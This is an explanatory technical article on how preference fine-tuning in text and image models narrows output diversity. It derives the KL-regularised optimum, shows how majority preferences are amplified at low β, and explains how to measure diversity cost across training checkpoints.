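# Measuring the diversity cost of preference fine-tuning in text and image models

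## What preference fine-tuning is and what it means for outputs to narrow

Preference fine-tuning is a stage in training generative models, the AI systems that write text or make images. It takes a model that can already produce such outputs and makes it more likely to produce the ones that people prefer, or the ones that score highly with a second model trained to predict people's preferences. Developers use some form of it on nearly all chat assistants and many image generators. The outputs usually improve by the raters' standards, but they often also become more alike.

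For each prompt, a generative model defines a probability distribution over outputs, and each output a user sees is one draw from it. A language model draws one token (a word or part of one) at a time, so the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. In *Diverse Preference Optimization*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fine-tuned model from Meta, for a random persona with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation. Thousands of first names would have fit the request, but the model produced "Astrid" more than 10% of the time.

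The prompt "a portrait of a baker" allows many faces, rooms and styles, and image models differ in how widely they spread probability over them. In *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) show preference-tuned image models that respond to varied prompts with much the same identity, style, layout and tone. The essay *Generative AI mode collapse* records the effect's popular names, "ChatGPTese" in text and "the Midjourney look" in images.

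### The training stages

In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text, mostly from the web. This produces a base model, which continues text rather than answering questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) prompts a base version of Llama 3.1 with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model continues with George W. Bush, then drifts to the governor of Florida, a gambling law and the calendar for 2009.

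Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues the next-token training used in pretraining, but on prompts paired with good responses, so that the model learns to answer. It is not preference fine-tuning, because the model learns to imitate given responses rather than learning from comparisons between them. SFT can still narrow the outputs, which matters later for determining which stage caused the narrowing.

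The next ingredient is a reward model. People see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, and developers train a network to give each response a single score that accounts for the picks. The usual assumption, the Bradley-Terry model, is that the probability of preferring response 1 to response 2 depends only on the difference of their scores:

P(1 preferred to 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

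A difference of 1 means that judges choose the higher-scoring response about 73% of the time, and a difference of 2 about 88%.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains the model to maximise that score, usually with a policy-gradient method. The model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and the update raises the probability of tokens in responses that scored better than expected and lowers it for tokens in responses that scored worse. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard choice in early RLHF, estimates the expected score with an additional network. It also stops adjusting a token's probability once it has moved by a set fraction in the favoured direction, which limits how much any one batch changes the model.

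Direct preference optimization (DPO) pursues the same objective as RLHF more simply, without a separate reward model or sampling loop. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) train the model directly on stored pairs of responses. Training raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the starting model, and makes the largest adjustments for pairs that the current model ranks in the wrong order.

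*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which returns to sampling but does not use PPO's additional network. The model generates a group of answers to one prompt, and the group's average score serves as the baseline. Suppose one answer in four scores 1 and the rest score 0. The average is 0.25, so the good answer is 0.75 above it and each bad one is 0.25 below. GRPO divides these differences by the group's standard deviation to set how strongly training makes each answer more or less likely. This calculation gives a good answer no extra credit for differing from the other good answers.

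GRPO is now common in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a program instead of a reward model checks whether a mathematical answer is correct or code passes its tests. RLVR rewards correctness rather than preference, and Lambert lists it as a separate kind of post-training. Developers combine it with preference fine-tuning, however. The final training stage of DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from 2025, used verifiable rewards for reasoning problems and preference reward models for everything else. Comparing a base model with a finished product therefore measures the effect of all of the post-training, not just the preference stage.

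### The tie to the reference model

A reward model only approximates human judgment, so a model that maximises its score without constraint finds responses that score well but read badly. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that language models trained this way often end up producing nonsense. RLHF therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference model, which is the model before preference fine-tuning. The penalty is a number β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much more probable a response is under the tuned model than under the reference model, on a logarithmic scale, averaged over the tuned model's responses. A larger β keeps the tuned model closer to the reference model. Some papers define β the other way round, so readers have to convert their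 results before comparing them.

According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty is meant to keep the model where the reward model is still accurate and to preserve variety. How well it preserves variety depends on its weight, β. Suppose a tuned model abandons half of the reference model's answers, counted by probability, and keeps the rest in their old proportions. Each remaining answer is now twice as probable, so the divergence is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, trained their models with β at 0.05. At that setting, the penalty for losing half the answers is about 0.035 units of reward, and any larger average gain in reward would outweigh it. On the Bradley-Terry scale, a gap of 0.035 corresponds to a preference of roughly 51 to 49. In RLVR, according to Lambert,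 many reasoning recipes switch the penalty off.

### The same idea for images

A diffusion model starts from random noise and, guided by the prompt, removes a little of it at each denoising step until an image remains. In training, these steps take the place of tokens. Each step is a small random draw whose probability the model can compute. The reward model scores the finished image, and a policy-gradient update makes the steps that led to high-scoring images more probable. Flow models learn a smooth path from noise to image that is normally deterministic once the starting noise is fixed, so reinforcement learning methods for them typically add randomness to the steps during training. Because an image reward model is a neural network, developers can also pass the gradient of its score back through the denoising steps instead of relying on trial and error.

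Preference fine-tuning also pushes image models towards similar outputs. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) takes its title from the extreme case, a distribution with all of its probability on a single point. An image model in that state would return the same picture every time for a given prompt, whatever noise it started from.

### Temperature and top-p

The output a user sees depends on both the model's probabilities and how the software samples from them. Temperature rescales the probabilities before each token is drawn. If three candidate tokens have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at temperature 1, they have about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 at temperature 0.5, and about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19 at temperature 2. Top-p sampling keeps the most probable tokens until their total probability reaches p and discards the rest. At temperature 1 with p at 0.9, it discards the third token and divides its probability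 between the first two in proportion to their own.

These settings can create or hide a good deal of variety, and they differ between studies. Kirk and colleagues sampled at temperature 1, while Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, used temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95, so the raw figures of the two studies are not comparable. Raising the temperature to counter narrowing makes bad tokens more likely as well as good ones, and quality fell sharply when Lanchantin and colleagues tried it on the persona prompt.

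### Mode collapse and diversity cost

Mode collapse is the concentration of a model's outputs on a few of the acceptable answers (a mode is a peak of a distribution). A model that merely stops giving wrong answers has not collapsed in this sense. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, define the term more strictly, relative to a target population such as survey respondents or programmers. A model shows mode collapse if two of its answers to the same prompt match or resemble each other more often than two answers from that population do, and over-dispersion if they do so less often. Both occur, and on programming problems some of the tested models started out with more varied solutions than the human ones.

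Model collapse, which is distinct from mode collapse, is the loss of rare cases when developers train successive models on the output of earlier ones. Even specialists mix up the terms. A study of how each step of fine-tuning changes diversity appears on one site as *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* and on another as *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*. The two are causally linked, though, because when a narrowed model supplies training data for the next model, the next model's outputs become narrower too.

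Diversity cost is the fall in a stated diversity measure between two checkpoints (saved versions of a model), under the same prompts and sampling settings. It doesn't require comparison with a target population, so it is easier to measure than mode collapse but less informative. For example, a model whose outputs were initially more varied than people's can have a large diversity cost and end up about as varied as people are.

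Diversity can fall at three levels. Within-prompt diversity is the variety among repeated answers to one prompt. To measure it, Kirk and colleagues drew 16 outputs for each of 500 inputs, scored the diversity of each set and averaged the scores. For across-prompt diversity, they took one output from each input and measured the pooled set, which shows whether a model answers in the same manner whatever the prompt. A model that writes exactly one story for every title has no within-prompt diversity but may have plenty across prompts.

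Between-model diversity is how much answers differ from one model to another. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) found that two of Alibaba's Qwen models returned the same motto, word for word, for a social media page about wealth and success. When between-model diversity is low, switching to another model or pooling answers from several yields little that is new.

### Measuring likeness with embeddings

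Identical mottos are easy to count, but more often two outputs make the same point in different words, and detecting that requires a measure of meaning. The common tool is an embedding, a vector (list of numbers) that represents a text or image. A separate network, called the encoder, assigns these vectors so that similar contents get vectors pointing in similar directions. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which equals their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at a right angle.

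Real encoders use hundreds of dimensions. Two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose an encoder gives these vectors, each of length 1:

- "Time is a river": (1, 0)
- "Time is a stream that carries us off": (0.96, 0.28)
- "Time is a thief": (0.6, 0.8)

| Pair | Cosine similarity | Distance (1 − similarity) |
|---|---|---|
| river, stream | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| river, thief | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| stream, thief | 0.80 | 0.20 |

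The mean pairwise distance is (0.04 + 0.40 + 0.20) / 3, or about 0.21. If the model had repeated the river sentence instead of writing the thief sentence, the mean would be about 0.03. Kirk et al. and Karouzos et al. both use this average to measure diversity in meaning. The Vendi score converts the same kind of similarities into an effective number of distinct outputs.

The similarity score has no natural threshold for "too alike". Answers to the same prompt share a topic and usually a format, which makes them similar even when their ideas differ. Jiang and colleagues treated average similarities above 0.8 as a sign of heavy repetition. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) found that 20% to 32% of pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same prompt also scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs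 did so two to three times as often, so an effect remains, but it is smaller than the raw similarity suggests.

### Why narrowing matters, and when it is welcome

Most obviously, users get fewer distinct alternatives when outputs narrow. Someone who asks for ten story ideas or ten candidate protein sequences wants ten different ones, and gets little from the same idea worded ten ways.

A less obvious loss affects methods that sample many answers and keep the best or most common one. Two models might each answer 30% of problems correctly on a single try. The first has an independent 30% chance on each attempt at any problem, while the second always repeats the same answer, which is right for 30% of the problems and wrong for the rest. With sixteen attempts per problem, the first model gets at least one correct answer on more than 99% of problems, while the second stays at 30%. A test that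 allows only one attempt per problem would not show this difference.

Preference fine-tuning can also underserve people whose views or tastes differ from the majority's. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which raters agreed with one another, or with the researchers, only 63% to 77% of the time. They point out that standard methods treat this disagreement as noise, so the majority's preference prevails. If 60% of raters like a formal tone and 40% an informal one, a single reward score can favour formality for everyone. The 40% may still get an informal tone by asking for it, if the tuned model can still produce one.

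Developers fine-tune models in order to remove some outputs. Wrong and dangerous answers add to measured diversity, so some loss of diversity is desirable. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half the population holds. A model should know of it but should not assert it in half of its answers. In a subtler example from Casper and colleagues, a model that is 90% sure of "yes" does better to answer "probably" every time than to answer "yes" nine times and "no" once. Its answers become identical, but the user can see the uncertainty in the wording. Karouzos and colleagues try to separate the loss of errors from the loss of correct answers on tasks with checkable answers, by measuring diversity over all outputs and then over only the correct ones. The share of the loss that came from discarding errors varied considerably between tasks. Stories and contested political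 questions have no such check, so someone has to decide which of the missing answers were worth keeping.

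## What the objective and the preference data predict

Some of the narrowing is predictable before training starts. The reference model's probabilities and the rewards determine the exact optimal solution to the RLHF objective, and at common settings that solution is already narrow. Raters' preference for familiar text and the way training samples responses can narrow the outputs further.

### The best solution of the RLHF objective

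For a given prompt, let p₀(y) be the probability of response y under the reference model, p(y) its probability under the tuned model, and r(y) its reward. RLHF looks for the p that maximises

J(p) = average of r(y) − β · KL(p ‖ p₀)

where KL(p ‖ p₀) is the average of ln p(y) − ln p₀(y), and both averages run over responses drawn from the tuned model. To find the best p, define a new distribution

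t(y) = p₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β · (ln t(y) − ln p₀(y) + ln Z). When this expression replaces the reward in J, the ln p₀ terms cancel and leave

J(p) = β ln Z − β · KL(p ‖ t)

The first term does not depend on p. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so J is highest when p equals t. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives a short proof along these lines. The result also holds for images, and *Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models* (2026) applies it both to a generator's outputs and to the random noise it makes them from.

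Dividing t for one response by t for another removes Z:

t(1) / t(2) = p₀(1) / p₀(2) · e^((r₁ − r₂)/β)

The optimal odds between two responses are therefore their odds under the reference model, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the difference in reward. When β is very large, that factor is close to 1 and the model stays close to the reference model. As β approaches zero, all the probability moves to the response with the highest reward, even if its lead is tiny. If several responses tie, they share the probability in proportion to their probabilities under the reference model.

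Without the penalty, this sharing rule no longer applies. Dymetman points out that every distribution over the top-scoring responses then gets the same reward, including one that always returns a single response.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) gave an earlier account of this solution in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, reading the formula as Bayes' rule with the reference model as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence. They argued that maximising reward alone would collapse the model onto its top-scoring outputs even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, and that the KL penalty explains why RLHF can keep a model fluent and varied. Later authors have used the same formula to explain why RLHF loses variety. The first reading fits large values of β, which keep the model close to the reference, and the second fits small values, which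 concentrate it on high-reward outputs.

A value of β means little without the scale of the rewards and the reference model. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. In Dymetman's example, a program gives valid outputs a reward of 1 and invalid ones 0, and the developer wants 90% of outputs to be valid. The β that achieves this is about 0.23 if 10% of the reference model's outputs are valid, and about twice that if half of them are. Two studies with the same β may therefore push their models toward high-reward outputs to quite different degrees.

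### How a majority becomes near-unanimity

Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A to answer B. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a reward model that fits these choices scores A higher than B by ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41. If the reference model gives both answers the same probability, the optimal odds of A to B are 1.5^(1/β). At β = 1 the odds are 1.5, so the tuned model reproduces the 60/40 split. At β = 0.1 they are 1.5^10, or about 58, so the tuned model gives answer A about 98% of the time.

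Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove the general version for two answers: the optimal probability of an answer is proportional to its reference probability times the share of raters who prefer it, raised to the power 1/β. They put the usual range of β at 0.01 to 0.1, which means raising the population's preferences to somewhere between the 10th and the 100th power. With an even reference model, the optimal share of answer A is:

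| Raters who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 52% | 69% | 83% | 99.97% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | 99.97% | over 99.9999% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

Slocum and colleagues predict the same effect in matters of style. They expect the optimal model to use one of two synonyms almost always, even when a person with no strong preference would use each about half the time. The strength of the effect depends on β. In the top row of the table, a 52/48 preference becomes near-certainty at β = 0.01, but at β = 0.1 the less popular word still appears in almost a third of responses.

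They also imagine a hard geometry problem that can be solved only with coordinates, although 60% of the preferred solutions use synthetic geometry (reasoning directly from the figure) and 40% use coordinates. A model that kept the 60/40 split would almost certainly try coordinates at least once in sixteen attempts. The optimal model at β = 0.1 would have only about a 24% chance of doing so.

Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss of diversity to the KL penalty, even though removing the penalty makes the loss worse. Their reason is that a single weight, β, controls two terms. Subtracting the KL divergence is the same as adding the entropy of the tuned model (a measure of how widely it spreads its probability) and the average log-probability of its responses under the reference model. A developer who lowers β to let the model move away from its starting point therefore also lowers the reward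 for variety. Slocum and colleagues propose giving the two terms separate weights.

Some of this amplification may be useful. Slocum and colleagues trained on a dataset in which raters disagreed 37% of the time, and they attributed much of that disagreement to random error. When disagreement is random error, favouring the majority removes mistakes, as taking a vote would. But a 60/40 split produces the same reward gap whether it comes from careless clicking or from settled differences in taste, so the objective amplifies both.

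### Low β and equal rewards

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) find that under two common conditions, the best solution often does not give high probability to all of the high-reward responses.

A low β is one condition under which the objective predicts a loss of diversity. If two responses are equally probable under the reference model and their rewards differ by 0.1, then at β = 0.001, a value in common use, the better one is about 10^43 times as probable as the other in the target distribution, so a model that matched this target perfectly would in effect give only one answer.

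When the reference probabilities differ as well, β determines how much extra reward a response needs to offset a lower starting probability. In one simulation, a response with a reward of 0.75 was about seven times as probable under the reference model as one with a reward of 1. The formula makes them equally probable at a β of about 0.13, and the trained model switched from the lower-reward response to the higher-reward one as β fell from 0.15 to 0.10. Both remain common only in a narrow range of β. By β = 0.01, the optimal odds in favour of the better response are about ten billion to one.

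The other condition is equal rewards, which are standard in RLVR because every correct answer scores 1. The reward factor in the odds formula is then 1, so two correct answers keep their reference odds whatever the value of β. If the reference model uses one correct method nine times as often as another, so does the optimal model.

If rewards are unequal and β is low, fine-tuning should make the model less diverse than the reference model. If all correct answers have the same reward, fine-tuning should leave their relative probabilities unchanged, so any concentration among them should already be present in the reference model.

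GX-Chen and colleagues also trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. Across a range of β values and random seeds, all but one run with a standard KL penalty ended up producing only one number. Most settled on 1, which the base model already favoured. The formula does not fully explain this collapse. Equal rewards should have left the odds between 1 and 2 unchanged, but runs that settled on 2 reversed them, so the training process itself must have added some narrowing. When the researchers adjusted the rewards to make good answers equally probable, many runs kept both numbers.

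### Replacing reverse KL with forward KL

The penalty in J averages over the tuned model's responses, which makes it a reverse KL divergence. The forward version, KL(p₀ ‖ p), averages over the reference model's responses. It is large when the tuned model drops something that the reference model often produced, so one would expect switching to it to preserve variety.

GX-Chen and colleagues show that the switch leads to a different target, which can also be narrow:

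t(y) = β · p₀(y) / (Λ − r(y))

Here Λ is a constant, larger than the highest reward, that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Equally rewarded answers still keep their reference odds. As β falls, Λ approaches the highest reward, and the best answer takes nearly all of the probability. In the 60/40 example, the forward-KL target gives answer A 89% at β = 0.1 and 99% at β = 0.01. Probability concentrates more slowly than under reverse KL because, at low β, answer B's share shrinks roughly in proportion to β rather than exponentially.

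GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that coverage depends mainly on β and on the relative sizes of the rewards and reference probabilities. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) put more weight on the choice of divergence. They argue that work on RLVR has relied too heavily on reverse KL and neglected alternatives that might prevent the loss of multi-attempt performance. The 60/40 example partly supports both views. Forward KL leaves the minority answer with more probability at the same β, but a low enough β still pushes that probability close to zero.

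### Raters' taste for familiar text

So far the rewards have been taken as given. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that human raters build a bias towards typical text into them. They draw on findings in psychology that people tend to like what they have seen before and to judge easily processed statements as truer and better. To represent this, they split the reward into the response's true usefulness, u(y), and a bonus for familiarity:

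r(y) = u(y) + α ln p₀(y)

(They also include a noise term.) The reference model's log-probability stands in for familiarity, because pretraining teaches a model which text is common. Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum gives

t(y) ∝ p₀(y)^(1 + α/β) · e^(u(y)/β)

When two answers are equally useful, the familiarity bonus favors the one that is more likely under the reference model. Without the bonus, the odds between them would stay the same as in the reference model, but any positive α raises those odds to the power 1 + α/β. At α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, the exponent is 6.7, which turns a 60/40 split into about 94/6. This could narrow the range of a model's jokes or stories even if the reward model learned the raters' preferences perfectly and training reached the optimum.

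The value of 0.57 comes from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues selected 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and found that the more typical response tended to receive a higher helpfulness rating. They estimated α at 0.57 using Llama 3.1 405B Base to measure typicality and at 0.65 using GLM 4.5 Base, with a margin of 0.07 in both cases.

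The direction of the effect is clearer than its size. Zhang and colleagues fitted α to the average log-probability per token, but the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response. For a response of 100 tokens, the total is 100 times the average, so the same preference corresponds to an α of 0.0057 in the formula. At β = 0.1, the exponent is then about 1.06 rather than 6.7. An exponent of 6.7 suits one-word answers better than stories. The ratio α/β is also meaningful only if the helpfulness ratings and the rewards used in training share a scale.

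Two equally correct responses may not be equally useful. The one in familiar wording may be easier to follow, so some of the measured bias may be a reasonable preference for clear writing. That preference would still push the model towards typical answers.

### Why training can overshoot the optimum

PPO and GRPO are on-policy methods, so they learn from responses generated by the current model or a very recent version of it. Answers that are already common therefore have the most influence on what the model learns.

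Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse this for a model that chooses from a fixed list of answers and maximises reward without a KL penalty. The logarithm of the odds between answers i and j changes at the rate

pᵢ · aᵢ − pⱼ · aⱼ

where a is an answer's reward minus the current average reward. Suppose one correct answer has a probability of 0.3, another has 0.1, and wrong answers make up the remaining 0.6. Correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, so the average reward is 0.4 and both correct answers are 0.6 above it. Multiplying by the probabilities gives 0.18 for the common answer and 0.06 for the rare one. The common answer pulls ahead, although both are equally good.

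In Sinha and colleagues' equation, if every possible answer earns the same reward, each a is zero and the odds do not move. The effect occurs only when some worse answers pull the average down, as they normally do in training. Their claim that collapse is inevitable and does not require unequal rewards is therefore broader than their equation supports. A KL penalty pushes against the drift, but they note that developers have to tune it carefully to prevent collapse.

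Training also uses a limited number of samples, which weakens the KL penalty when an answer becomes rare. In the 60/40 example, answer B has a probability of about 1.7% at the optimum for β = 0.1, so a group of sixteen responses will contain no instance of it 76% of the time. Developers usually estimate the penalty from the same responses, so in those groups the estimate has no term for answer B. Updates that make the sampled answers more probable also tend to make answer B less probable. The estimate can still be right on average over many groups, because answer B produces a strong correction whenever it appears. But if its probability falls to one in a million, it may not appear again during the run.

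*The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) similarly argues that in RLVR, a correct answer the model is unlikely to sample provides no learning signal, and that reverse KL imposes little or no penalty where the tuned model assigns little probability. The paper also describes such a loss in Qwen2.5-Math models, which can reason in either code or ordinary language but gradually moved to ordinary language alone during RLVR.

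Some collapse occurs even without sampling error. Dymetman built a toy model that writes sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three. A sequence is valid, and earns a reward of 1, when its first and last tokens match, as they do in nine of the 27 possible sequences. The tuned model chose each token based only on the previous one, so it could not learn to match the first and last tokens in general, but it could learn to repeat a single token. Dymetman calculated every probability and gradient exactly. At β = 0.2, the three sequences made of one repeated token held 97% of the probability, and at β = 0.1 a single sequence held 97%. The ideal target would have given about 49% to the other six valid sequences.

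When Dymetman gave the model access to both earlier tokens, so that it could represent the ideal target, training at low β still collapsed. Starting from a solution trained at a moderate β reduced the collapse considerably, which suggests that the rapid early shift towards valid outputs caused it. A three-token model cannot show how large this effect is in a real model, and Dymetman presents the argument as a qualitative prediction.

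The software may not apply the intended penalty. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) shows that several ways of coding the KL term produce the wrong gradient, even on average. The β reported for a training run may therefore not match the β in the formula.

### Does a KL penalty rule out collapse?

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same optimum to argue that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse. The factor e^(r/β) is never zero, so if the reference model gives every response some probability (full support), the optimal model does too. The paper concludes that the model cannot collapse to a deterministic or low-support distribution.

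The formula implies full support, but full support guarantees very little variety. When 80% of raters prefer answer A and β is 0.1, answer B keeps a probability of about one in a million. Any diversity measure based on a few dozen samples would therefore give the same result as if the model had only one answer.

The size of the penalty explains how both things can be true. *CARE-RFT* (2026), which studies a modified reverse KL, describes the penalty for pushing a response's probability down as effectively unbounded. That is correct for the penalty per unit of probability removed, which keeps rising as the probability approaches zero, so the optimum never reaches zero. But the total penalty stays small. In the earlier example, a model that gives up half of its answers incurs a penalty of about 0.69β.

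A KL penalty can still be much better than none. *Ring-Zero* (2026) reports that removing the penalty made reinforcement learning fail on a trillion-parameter model. With the penalty, training remained stable and the model avoided an early collapse in entropy. That supports using a penalty to keep training stable, but a stable run can still reduce a minority answer to a tiny share.

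## Choosing the prompts, the samples and the baseline

The theory predicts that preference fine-tuning at a low β will concentrate a model's probability on few answers. To measure how much variety a real model lost, researchers sample answers before and after the preference stage and compare the two sets. The result depends on what counts as a different answer, which prompts they use and how they draw the samples. Judging whether the answers are too alike also requires a baseline, and the dispute over *Artificial Hivemind* shows how much the choice of baseline matters.

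### Deciding which differences count

Two solutions to an algebra problem should end in the same number but may reach it by different routes. Two stories with the same plot are close to repeats even if no sentence matches. Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, therefore define diversity separately for each kind of task. They ask whether a user would see two answers as meaningfully different, and spell out what that means in eight categories:

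| Task | Example | What counts as different |
|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | The largest Spanish-speaking country | Nothing |
| Several correct answers | Any Spanish-speaking country | Another correct answer |
| Random choice | Roll an imaginary die | Another option |
| Problem with a checkable solution | Count the divisors of 196 | Another method |
| Open design problem | A comfortable room that uses little energy | Another strategy |
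| Factual explanation | Why Isaac Newton is famous | Another factual perspective |
| Creative writing | A riddle | Other creative elements, such as plot or genre |
| Advice or opinion | A Mother's Day gift | Another view |

On questions with only one correct answer, models gave about two distinct answers per five attempts when Jain and colleagues raised the temperature or asked in general terms for different answers. At least one of the two had to be wrong, but if a measure counts every difference as a gain, this result would register as an improvement.

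To check the categories against human judgment, Jain and colleagues had 22 people mark 105 pairs of GPT-4o answers as "same" or "different". Half the people used a general definition and half used the definition for the specific task. The majority verdicts of the two groups correlated at 0.90, so the categories largely match the distinctions people draw without them. Language models that judged the pairs with the task's definition correlated with the general group at 0.90 to 0.94, while embedding distance correlated at 0.78 and vocabulary overlap at 0.63.

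Jain and colleagues conclude that using one measure for all tasks misses distinctions that people care about. Their evidence is stronger for factual tasks than for creative ones, and each category had only 15 pairs. Embedding distance was a poor measure on questions with one correct answer, where its correlation with the human verdicts was only 0.43, while the judges matched them perfectly. An encoder can easily place "It is Mexico" close to "It is Spain". For creative writing, embedding distance is a reasonable first measure, since its correlation was 0.79, better than two of the three judges.

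Whether diversity appears to fall can depend on the measure. Other researchers had found that the entropy of a model's token probabilities falls during alignment training, but in preliminary experiments, Jain and colleagues found that functional diversity does not necessarily fall with it.

### Prompts and checkpoints

Most of the prompts should have several good answers, because otherwise a fall in diversity may only mean that the model makes fewer mistakes. Jiang and colleagues built a large collection of such prompts, Infinity-Chat, from WildChat, a log of real conversations with chatbots. They had GPT-4o sort 37,426 short English queries by whether they allow more than one valid response. That left 26,070 open-ended queries, of which 58% ask for creative content and 15% for brainstorming. They used 100 hand-checked queries in their experiments. Some questions with a single correct answer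 would be a useful control, since extra variety in the answers to those can only be error.

Measuring diversity with a single prompt can be very misleading. Schaeffer and colleagues asked fifteen models for metaphors on twelve topics, and the average similarity between answers from the same model ranged from 0.74 for food to 0.85 for time. Testing only "time" would therefore have made the models look more repetitive than testing only "food".

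The training data may also contain the test prompts, which could narrow the answers to those prompts more than to others. Karouzos and colleagues searched their models' post-training data for 13-token sequences from their fifteen test sets. Nine sets had an overlap of 2% or less, and the other six had between 7% and 30%. They kept the six, flagged them, and checked that their results agreed with those from the other nine.

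The checkpoints being compared should differ by only one training stage. Karouzos and colleagues used Olmo 3, an open family of models whose developers released checkpoints after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), DPO and reinforcement learning, in that order. The drop in diversity from the SFT checkpoint to the DPO checkpoint is due to the DPO stage alone.

Reading the training recipe helps in interpreting comparisons between released checkpoints. Olmo 3 has a "Think" line, which reasons at length before answering, and an "Instruct" line, which answers directly. The SFT stage of the Instruct line started from the Think line's SFT checkpoint rather than from the base model, so comparing Instruct-SFT with the base model measures the combined effect of two rounds of supervised training. The two lines also used different preference data for DPO, so each line shows only the effect of DPO with one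 dataset from one starting point.

For most commercial models, no earlier checkpoint is available, so a researcher can measure how similar their answers are but not how much any one training stage reduced their diversity.

### Sampling settings and the number of samples

Both checkpoints need the same temperature and top-p, but the measured loss of diversity still depends on which values are chosen. Suppose the reference model splits its probability 60/40 between two one-token answers and the tuned model splits it 90/10. At temperature 1, two samples from the reference model differ 48% of the time and two from the tuned model 18% of the time, a fall of 62%. At temperature 0.6, the figures for the same two models are about 45% and 5%, a fall of 89%.

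Karouzos and colleagues ran every Olmo checkpoint at temperature 0.6, although the recommended setting for the base model is 1.0. Using the same temperature throughout is defensible for a controlled comparison, but the size of the diversity loss they measured is specific to that temperature. Repeating the comparison at two or three temperatures would show how much the loss depends on the setting.

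Commercial models do not always allow sampling settings to be matched exactly. Schaeffer and colleagues used temperature 1 and top-p 0.9 for most of their models, but Anthropic advises against setting both at once, so they set only the temperature for its models. Providers also withdraw models, which is a good reason to save every raw answer. Two of the fifteen models were no longer available when they ran a follow-up check.

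The number of samples per prompt should also be the same for each model, because larger samples turn up more rare answers. An answer with a probability of 5% has a 56% chance of appearing at least once in 16 samples and a 92% chance in 50. Counts of distinct answers grow with the sample size, and an effective number cannot exceed the number of samples. The mean pairwise distance does not tend to rise with sample size, but it is noisy when the sample is small.

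Karouzos and colleagues drew 16 answers per prompt, for about 500 prompts in most of their test sets. Jiang and colleagues drew 50 for each of 100 prompts. Fifty answers make 1,225 pairs, but the pairs are far from independent because each answer appears in 49 of them, so error bars should be calculated from the variation between prompts.

### Length, format and chat templates

A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before its answer. Karouzos and colleagues removed this reasoning before computing any score, so their results describe only the variety of the final answers. If they had included the reasoning for one checkpoint but not for another, the scores would not have been comparable.

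Ordinary differences in length matter as well. A simple measure of varied wording is the number of distinct words or short phrases divided by the total number, and it tends to fall as texts get longer, because common words recur. Karouzos and colleagues used a version that divides by the number of distinct items one would expect from random draws:

U / (V · (1 − ((V − 1)/V)^T))

Here U is the number of distinct items, T the total number and V the size of the model's vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 100,000, sixteen answers of 200 tokens each have a total of 3,200 and an expected count of about 3,150. The correction then changes the score by less than 2%, so comparing the lengths directly is safer. Karouzos and colleagues did so and found that length did not explain which models were more diverse.

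Chat models receive their prompts in a chat template, a fixed set of markers that show where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. Base models normally receive plain text. Comparing the two in their usual formats therefore varies both the training and the prompt format.

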